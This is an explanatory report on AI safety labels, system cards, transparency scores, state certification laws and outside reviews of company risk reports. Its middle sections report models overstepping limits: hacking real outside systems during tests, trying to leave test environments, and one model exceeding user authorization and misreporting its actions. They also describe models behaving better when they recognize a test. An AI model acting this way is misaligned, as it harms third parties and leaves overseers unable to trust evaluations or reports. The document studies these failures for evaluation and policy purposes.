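In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski et al. (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the census. People said a label would increase their trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. A label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but did less to ease worries about how well a system performed.

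Later studies found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally didn't affect people's trust in an AI system, though trust rose among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted a seal showing that someone had formally verified the system, but they understood this kind of seal least.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves a certain way for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only a sample. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such a proof would persuade people to let an automated adviser invest their money. In the study, 520 people in Germany imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it an adviser should invest. Some got an automated adviser with no assurance, some got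 one with a TÜV certificate, and some got one with a proof that it followed clients' preferences. A comparison group got a human adviser with a professional certificate.

| Adviser | Average trust, from 1 to 5 | Average sum invested | Median sum invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Automated, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Automated, proven | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
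| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The three automated advisers showed no statistically significant differences in trust or money, though the study could have missed a small effect. But the proof made people feel they understood the adviser better (3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 without any assurance), even though most could not have checked the proof.

The certificate may have had so little effect because of its wording. It stated that the adviser met the necessary standards for its work, but that this didn't ensure that the adviser functioned correctly. The seal on a toaster carries no such caveat, and a seal without one might have raised trust more.

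Tausch and colleagues then told participants that the adviser had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year over five years. This news affected trust far more than the certificate or the proof had. People who use AI systems may likewise come to rely on their own experience, which is a poor guide to rare failures because someone could use a model for months without encountering the fault that a label warned about.

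### Does trust follow quality?

More trust in an AI system is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. To test whether a label helps people tell good systems from bad ones, researchers have to vary the quality of the systems as well as the label.

*Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the AI consulting firm OwnYourAI, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Some of the systems were certified, and some were unreliable. Before anyone had used the systems, certified ones scored 3.53 for trust and uncertified ones 3.19, and people reported being slightly less vigilant about the certified ones. Participants had not yet seen a system make a mistake, so a certificate could raise trust in an unreliable system as much as in a reliable one.

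After people had used the systems, reliability mattered most for trust. A system that performed badly disappointed people more if it was certified, which reduced their trust in it. But certification also made people more likely to follow an unreliable system's correct advice. A certificate can therefore raise trust too much at the start and still help some people use a flawed system sensibly.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 330 participants each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a patch of skin looked cancerous. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned a small monetary bonus for every correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

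Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw each system's accuracy on a test. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which did badly in use. The table shows how often a chosen system would be right, calculated from these figures. The researchers expected people who decided for themselves to be right about 55% of the time.

| Bad systems out of ten | System chosen at random | System chosen from those with high scores |
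|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

With six bad systems, delegating to AI is a good choice only if people can see the scores. With nine, people do better to ignore the AI systems even if they can see the scores.

Participants used the scores well when choosing between systems, and mostly avoided systems with low scores. The benefit was large enough to make up for a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it shrank when nearly all systems were bad. But the scores didn't change how often people delegated to AI. Without scores, people used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad.

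Another 30 participants faced nine bad systems and one good one, but had full information, so they could always identify the good one. They still delegated only about 58% of their decisions, and earned around 20% less than they would have by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be one reason.

These results suggest that a label can help people pick the best model available without helping them decide whether any model is good enough. The second decision often matters more for safety. A hospital that compares five models by their grades might pick the best one and use it for diagnosis even though none of the five is good enough for that. Listing the uses a model had passed or failed alongside its grade might help, though Erlei and colleagues didn't test such a label.

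### What people look for on their own

The researchers in these experiments showed people the label, which is one reason labels tend to have smaller effects in shops than in the laboratory. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, asked 21 American users how they had chosen their AI tools. They didn't mention security or privacy in the recruitment notice, to avoid prompting particular answers.

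Popularity was the main factor for 14 of the 21 people, and 10 of those took it as a sign that a tool would protect them. One reasoned that if a tool as big as ChatGPT had a problem, everyone else would have it too. This is partly reasonable, because researchers and journalists examine popular products more closely. But a tool can also be popular because it came out first or is free.

Information about security and privacy rarely affected which tool participants started using. Many found it incomplete or didn't believe it. Later, though, these doubts made participants reluctant to use a tool for sensitive purposes and sometimes contributed to their giving it up. Participants wanted independent evaluations and information they could look up when they needed it. A label might therefore have more effect when someone is about to upload a medical record than when they sign up.

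The study included only 21 people, most of them daily users, so it can't show how common these habits are. One of the researchers works at Google, which makes one of the tools participants used.

### Developers and companies

Professional readers also seem to do better with a short document, even though they have more reason to study a long one. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) tested a one-page card listing an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards and accuracy against a full report containing similar information. The 235 participants read about two supermarket systems, one that recognized customers' faces at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park. Each person got the card for one system and the report for the other, and wrote an email supporting or opposing each.

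| Readers | Email quality out of 5, report and card | Time taken, report and card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 AI developers | 2.17, 3.53 | 7 min 40 s, 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31, 3.59 | 9 min 55 s, 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91, 2.92 | 6 min 34 s, 5 min 26 s | 70% |

Two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. They gave higher marks to emails with a clear recommendation and arguments about risks, safeguards and benefits, which are also headings on the card. The result shows that a card can make facts easier to find and use, but a writer may still argue well for the wrong decision.

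Some readers thought the card was too simple for a complicated decision, and one developer suspected that it left something out. Bogucka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a short model card was easier for non-experts to understand than a long one but made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Their own card has a code that links to the full report.

For *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, mostly practitioners who worked with AI. The researchers showed them labels for two image-recognition models, based on the energy labels on European appliances. Interviewees liked the simplicity, although some misunderstood parts of the label. One called it "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". Their trust in the label depended heavily on who would issue it, and they disagreed about whether companies should certify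 their own models.

The labels also drew interviewees' attention to energy use, which many reports on AI models neglect. A safety label could similarly make developers think about a risk they had overlooked, and perhaps think less about risks it left out. But Fischer had helped develop this kind of label, and five of the interviewees had worked with at least one of the researchers.

Researchers can study what developers actually do on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and download counts are public. In late 2022, Liang, Rajani and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 popular models with little or no documentation (*What's documented in AI?*, 2024). They compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models.

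Weekly downloads rose by 29% for one batch of 16 models. They rose by 2.2% for the other batch of 26, about the same as for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, though the comparison models went through the same holiday. The mixed result leaves it unclear how much a card increases downloads.

A much larger study, *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), has since found a similar link among 66,909 models on the same site, though it was not an experiment. Cards for the most downloaded tenth had a median length of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom four-fifths. Cards for popular models also had more code examples and more links to papers. Whether a model's listing included test results in a standard format had almost no relation to its downloads.

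Good documentation may attract users, or the teams behind popular models may have more time to write it. Either way, downloads don't show whether developers chose safer models. A card that explains how to install a model can make it more popular even if nobody reads the section on risks.

None of these experiments followed a company through a purchase. The compliance experts in the card study were the closest to corporate buyers, but they judged imaginary systems for a small payment. Some large buyers ask for documents. In December 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to request model or system cards, among other documents, when they buy large language models. The aim was mainly to check for political bias. An agency that collects a card may still choose on price.

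Insurers could put more pressure on producers by charging less to cover safer models, but some have moved to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that excludes every generative model has no reason to read a system card, because a good one wouldn't change the policy. Safety documents would matter more to insurers that had to set a price for covering these models.

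### Harm to the buyer and harm to others

The users Cao and colleagues interviewed worried about their own data, partly because the interviews were about security and privacy. Buyers have a reason to avoid a model that leaks their data. But if a model helps a stranger write malicious software, its other customers may lose nothing. They may even prefer such a model, because one that refuses dangerous requests will sometimes refuse legitimate ones too.

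Suppose a company could pay an extra $100,000 a year for a model that is harder to misuse, and doing so would prevent an average of $1 million a year in harm to strangers. Society would benefit overall, but the company would bear all of the cost and get none of the benefit. With an accurate label, the company would know about the difference but still have no financial reason to choose the safer model.

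Car buyers face a similar choice, because a heavy car protects the people inside it but endangers people in other cars. In 2014, Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer estimated that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 47%. A crash rating that covers only a car's own occupants gives buyers no reason to consider the danger to others.

Internet-connected cameras are perhaps the closest comparison to AI. In 2016, attackers used Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras, video recorders and routers, to disrupt access to sites including Twitter and Netflix. Many of the devices kept working, so their owners had little reason to notice. A security label that covered only spying on the owner would have left out this risk.

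In a stated-choice survey published in 2013, Brent Rowe and Dallas Wood found that American internet users would pay something to reduce the risk their computers posed to other people, but would pay more to protect themselves from identity theft. The real difference between the two amounts could be larger, since people in surveys may want to appear considerate.

Coffee purchases give firmer evidence. In 2015, Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira reported an experiment in an American grocery chain. Sales of two popular coffees were almost 10% higher with a Fair Trade label, which promises better terms for farmers, than with a neutral one. Sales of the more expensive labelled coffee held steady when the shops raised its price by 8%, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% when its price rose by 9%.

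Many shoppers therefore cared about farmers they would never meet, but those who bought the cheaper coffee cared much less once it cost them more. Some may also have expected the labelled coffee to taste better. Buyers would probably be harder to persuade to pay for preventing misuse of an AI model, because they can't picture who would benefit.

Concern for others can also depend on the market. Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao ran laboratory markets in which the version of a product that was cheaper to make harmed a third person. Many buyers in Switzerland paid more for the harmless version, even when sellers faced more competition. The harmful version was more common in the markets in China, although participants in the two countries showed similar concern for others outside the market.

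Another drawback of publishing a score for resistance to misuse is that criminals can read it too. A producer with a poor grade might lose a few conscientious customers, while attackers might use the grade to choose which model to try. This is less of a problem if a model must meet a minimum standard before it goes on sale.

Buyers would have a stronger reason to consider the risk to other people if they had to pay for the harm. If a company were liable when its AI agent broke into someone else's computer, it would want to know how likely that was, and so would its insurer. Liability would do less to protect people from a criminal who used the same model from a separate account, since the company would have had no part in the attack.

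A label can also combine protection for the buyer with protection for others. The card that Bogucka and colleagues designed shows who faces each risk, including people who never chose the system. Euro NCAP, Europe's main crash-test programme, rated pedestrian protection separately until 2009, so a car could earn five stars for protecting its occupants and only one or two for protecting pedestrians. It then went further than the card by making pedestrian protection a fifth of the overall score and requiring a minimum level of it for five stars. Even people who chose a five-star car only to protect their own family would then get one that gave pedestrians some protection.

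## What system cards have disclosed and how well they matched the models

A label needs facts that often only the AI company has, whether it covers harm to the buyer or to strangers. Companies publish some of these facts in system cards and others in separate risk reports, where they argue that a group of models is safe enough to use. A label based on these documents would have the same gaps and mistakes.

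### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on what they publish about their main models, such as the sources of the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest scores, from December 2025.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | How the team got its information |
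|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, public documents for six |

The fall in 2025 partly reflects changes in the index. The researchers replaced many of the questions and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Anthropic's and Google's fell by five or six.

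Most of the companies publish results from tests of their models' abilities and risks, but they often describe their methods too briefly for anyone else to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests. A model that has seen the test questions in training can score well without having the ability being tested.

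Some cards have come too late to help people who chose a model in its first week, and others have not come at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable). xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card six weeks later.

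### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but its main requirements are for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model or substantially modify an old one, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They can remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish.

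SB 53 doesn't name the tests a company must run. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. The drawback is that two companies can both comply by publishing documents that a buyer can't compare, because the law requires a long report rather than the equivalent of a facts panel on a label.

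Publishing a system card late for a model above the compute threshold would now break the law. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the largest companies.

The law has produced less public evidence about incidents. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, but the office doesn't have to publish its first anonymous summary until January 2027. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so a company may not have to report an AI agent that breaks into a computer and hurts nobody. The Carnegie report recommends making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also treats basic questions as open, such as how detailed the frameworks should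 be. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, so California's answers may matter outside the state.

### Is silence punished?

The index shows little sign of unravelling, in which companies disclose because buyers distrust those that don't. Stanford HAI, the university institute that publicized the results, concludes that disclosure mainly reflects each company's own priorities rather than industry-wide incentives.

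The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Products bunch at a pass mark in a similar way, though their makers are trying to earn a seal rather than avoid embarrassment.

Business customers may be an exception. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the four business-focused companies about five times as many points as the others for disclosures about data, computing power and other inputs. This is consistent with business customers having more power to bargain for information. But companies that prepared their own reports for the index also scored higher, so part of the gap may come from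 the effort they put into reporting.

Even a large buyer may accept a missing system card. xAI released Grok 4 without a public card in July 2025, and less than a week later the US Department of Defense announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. The department gave similar contracts to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It had presumably chosen xAI before the release, and it may have seen private documents.

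Companies that withhold safety information do attract political criticism. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its safety commitments in its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the MP Liam Byrne criticized Anthropic in September 2026, after reports that it had not given the UK's AI Security Institute early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. This criticism probably gives companies some reason to disclose, but there is no good evidence that they have lost many customers over it.

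Companies sometimes publish bad news voluntarily. Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 discloses several of the company's own mistakes in training and monitoring. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the company credit for this, provided it didn't leave out anything worse. Readers can't check for omissions, so even a very candid report leaves them with some of the doubt they would have if the company had published nothing.

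### A low-risk verdict with weak support

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, including a section on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims or takes actions its developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. But METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training.

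They also judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If the methods would have missed a higher risk, the report's estimate could still be correct, but it would not be evidence that the risk was no higher.

Suppose a reader starts out 90% sure that a company's models are low-risk. The company always publishes a low-risk verdict when its models are low-risk, and does so 80% of the time when they aren't. Reading the verdict should raise the reader's confidence only to about 92%. If better methods cut that 80% to 10%, the same verdict should raise it to 99%. Readers couldn't tell which case they were in from a label that showed only the verdict.

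The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions.

METR reached a similar mixed verdict on whether Anthropic's models could dangerously speed up AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A warning label would have depended on whether they had crossed it, so two honest assessors could agree about the danger and still disagree about whether the models should carry a label.

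Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR explains in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who saw it.

Outside review can still improve a report. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines METR described.

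### Incidents that tests before release had missed

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's released models have.

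Anthropic published a longer assessment in September, which added a fourth incident and revised the explanation of the first three. In July, it had described those three as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It now concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

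Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing before release didn't warn it of misalignment this severe. Its system cards had described milder forms, such as Claude Fable 5 justifying price-fixing in a simulated business after calling it unethical. A careful reader of the cards would therefore have known about this kind of fault but not how serious it could become, while someone who saw only a letter grade would probably not have known about it.

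The company's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case. A second search covered about 481 million and found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic then tested eight models in simulations of similar situations. In a hacking exercise, the researchers counted runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving someone or breaking into an outsider's system. In a set of coding and data tasks, they counted runs in which a model tried to leave its test environment without permission.

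| Model | Severe harm in hacking exercise | Tried to leave environment in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did badly on both, but the ranking of the other models depends heavily on the test. Opus 4.7 looks safer than Opus 5 in the hacking exercise and much less safe in the other tasks. If a label weighted the two columns equally, Mythos 5.1 would come first, with a failure rate of 16.5% against 19% for Sonnet 5. If the hacking exercise counted for three-quarters of the grade, Sonnet 5 would come first, with 15.5% against about 25% for Mythos 5.1.

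These results, like ImpactBench's failure rates, come from stress tests in which an automated tester tries to provoke the models. Anthropic is reluctant to rank the models precisely. A third simulation imitated parts of an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face. None of the eight models attacked, so the test could not distinguish between them.

### Models that recognize tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident with Claude Mythos 5 during a hacking exercise in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found no resulting harm.

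When AISI recreated the situation, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. Their better scores are hard to interpret because the models may have better judgement, or may behave better when they think someone is watching. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about the explanation, with Anthropic pointing to improved training and AISI more concerned about awareness of the test.

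Suppose an old model and a new one both misbehave in 30% of tasks they believe are real, and never in tasks they recognize as tests. The old model recognizes 20% of tests and the new one 60%. The old model will then fail 24% of tests and the new one 12%, although the new one is no safer in use.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. A model that treats the exercise as a game might be more careful with real people. Anthropic also found these newer models less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that they were in a simulation. AISI saw a different result in its own recreation. The result may depend on how realistic each simulation was.

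However, a model's claim that it is in a simulation is a poor excuse for bad behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on AISI's incident, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The report recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

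This makes a failed test stronger evidence than a passed one. A failure shows that a model is capable of the behaviour in at least some conditions, but a model may pass only because it recognized that it was being tested. Volkswagen's diesels also passed tests by detecting them, but in that case investigators could find the software responsible. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may notice tests more often than it believes.

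Tests can also miss rare faults. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed cases. If a model sabotaged research once in 1,000 tasks, a test with 300 runs would miss it 74% of the time. A clean result is evidence against common faults, but a model that will carry out millions of tasks also needs safeguards against rare ones.

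### Publishing only the best score

Companies can also mislead buyers with accurate scores by choosing which ones to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, and companies often cite the ranking when they launch a model.

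Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies could test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score up or down by about 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, even if every vote is honest. A producer gets the same advantage by trying several certifiers and publishing only a pass.

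Testing many versions can also help a company find one that really is better, so the practice isn't always deceptive. Scoring the chosen version again with new votes separates real quality from luck. The site's operators replied that any advantage from selection was small and faded as new votes came in after release. They also disputed some of the study's figures. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which sells competing models.

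A published score may also belong to a different model from the one people get, as happened with Llama 4. Meta announced a high Chatbot Arena score for an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second, but the version it released to developers later ranked 32nd. Chatbot Arena measures what people like rather than safety, but a company could publish safety scores from a different version in the same way. A certifier could prevent this by testing the released version.

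### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

In the clearest recent case of an AI company acting on bad test results, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026.

OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that in tests the model was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what users had authorized and less reliable in reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Cancelling the launch was probably a real sacrifice, because OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

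OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its own standards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, so it expanded its safety tests and paused some internal work. It released the model on 3 September with stronger protections, and its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model had reached the critical level.

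OpenAI made its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra before buyers had a system card to read, so no customer had rejected the model because of its scores. The company attributes the decision to its own standards, but it is unclear whether the prospect of publication influenced the decision.

But OpenAI knew that releasing the model would mean publishing a safety report. It had published results for GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so journalists could easily have seen that the new model was worse. It was also under scrutiny after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Any of these could have made a release less attractive, and people inside the company may not know how much each mattered.

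Comparing the models that companies release with those they use only internally, which don't need a public card, could help show whether publishing cards affects companies' standards. If companies apply the same standards to both, publication probably adds little. If they tolerate worse results in internal models, publication may matter, although the smaller number of users could also explain the difference.

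Anthropic faced a similar choice with Mythos 5 and decided the other way. It trained two versions, one with some extra training in respecting limits. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. After the incidents, Anthropic concluded that leaving out the training had been a mistake and had probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

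A label using Anthropic's tests at the time might have given both versions the same grade. The label would then have given Anthropic no reason to choose the safer version, and customers would have preferred the more usable one. OpenAI's tests showed a difference large enough for the company to act on. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a label's effect on producers depends heavily on whether its tests can detect small differences that matter.

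*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. A company that sets its own standard can also lower it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### How a card goes out of date

A year after purchase, a refrigerator still uses about as much electricity as it did when its maker tested it, but an AI company can replace its main model within weeks, or change what the current one can do without altering the model itself.

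The system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly this happens. OpenAI published it on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI (2026) lists the later changes:

- On 22 September, it corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests, because an error in the setup had affected the originals.
- The same day, it added results for two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
- It had also changed some of its alignment tests, so it added new results for Astra on the updated versions.
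- On 29 September, it added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

A copy of the card saved on the first day would have had some wrong scores within three weeks and no information about the agents within four. Keeping a public list of changes is good practice, and retesting Astra lets readers compare it with the newer models. But a grade on a shop's website or in a purchasing contract won't update automatically.

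The agents are the harder case because the underlying model stayed the same, yet a failure rate that was acceptable for the chatbot may be far too high for the agent. If a model makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a person who gives it ten tasks a day will see a mistake about once every three years. An agent that carries out 1,000 tasks a day will make one every ten days. If the agent can also spend money or delete files, each mistake may do more damage than a bad answer in a chat.

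Other changes can have a similar effect, such as when a developer connects a model to the internet, lets it remember past conversations or removes a filter that blocks too many legitimate requests. Anthropic's incidents happened in tests without the usual safeguards, and the company later found that the hacking filters on its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. Whoever issues a grade therefore needs to state which tools and safeguards were in place during the test. Buyers would have to check that their own version matched, which many consumers could not do.

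New evidence can also change what a company knows about an old model. Anthropic revised its view of Mythos 5 after release, and the fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 from eight months earlier. The company now plans to publish regular findings about its models' behaviour, separately from system cards. A label would similarly need a way to downgrade a model that people were already using.

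Outside reviews also take time. The automated research section of the August risk report covered models as of mid-July, and METR's two reviews of the report appeared 14 and 16 weeks after that. By then, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. A low-risk verdict that depends on a model's limited abilities is especially likely to become outdated, because each new model is meant to be more capable.

SB 53 requires a new report when a company substantially modifies a model. This clearly includes major retraining, but it is less clear whether it includes giving an unchanged model access to a user's email, bank account or computer. A user deciding whether to turn on that access could be reading an old system card that is accurate in every detail but describes a much less risky product.

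## Who would certify AI models, and on what terms

Someone has to decide when a new feature invalidates an earlier safety verdict, and four American states passed laws in 2026 that could affect who does. California's and Connecticut's laws provide for independent verification organizations (IVOs), while Virginia's only orders a study of them. Illinois requires audits of the largest AI companies but does not award a label. No IVO is operating under any of these laws yet.

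### What the states have passed

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law, as printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write rules for designating IVOs and for ending a designation. It sets no deadline for designating an IVO and doesn't require AI companies to hire one.

The second law, AB 1405, covers AI auditors more broadly. The agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may check whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires. A grade like the AI Nutrition Label measures how a model behaves rather than whether a company complies with the law, so a university could probably issue one without registering.

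To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies contact details, any certifications, a short description of its services and its standard procedure, but takes no test of skill. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. But auditors must also print their registration number on advertisements, where a buyer could easily take it for a mark of quality. In 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

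Connecticut's governor signed a pilot scheme into law on 2 June 2026 (LegiScan, *CT HB05222*, 2026). It runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AI companies can choose whether to take part. The department must run the pilot "within available appropriations" (Connecticut General Assembly, *Public Act No. 26-100*, 2026), so the law guarantees it no extra money.

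The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. In that time, IVOs have to apply, win approval, find clients and assess those clients' models. The department may be able to count participants, but serious accidents are rare, so it is unlikely to learn whether verified models cause fewer of them.

Under Virginia's law, a legislative commission is to study independent verification organizations and recommend how to license them. Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

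Illinois went further in one respect by making audits compulsory. AI companies with revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. A company with a weak plan could therefore get a good report by following it.

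### What SB 813 lost on the way

The first version of SB 813 offered AI companies a much larger reward. Certification would have been a defence against any claim for injury or property damage caused by a certified model, except a claim of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this near-total immunity. It gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts it in its cars anyway. If one of the cars then killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could not recover damages from that company or the software's developer.

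The committee also expected immunity to discourage companies from looking for problems. A company using a certified model would be safer in court if it didn't examine the model closely, because nobody could then show that the company had caused harm on purpose.

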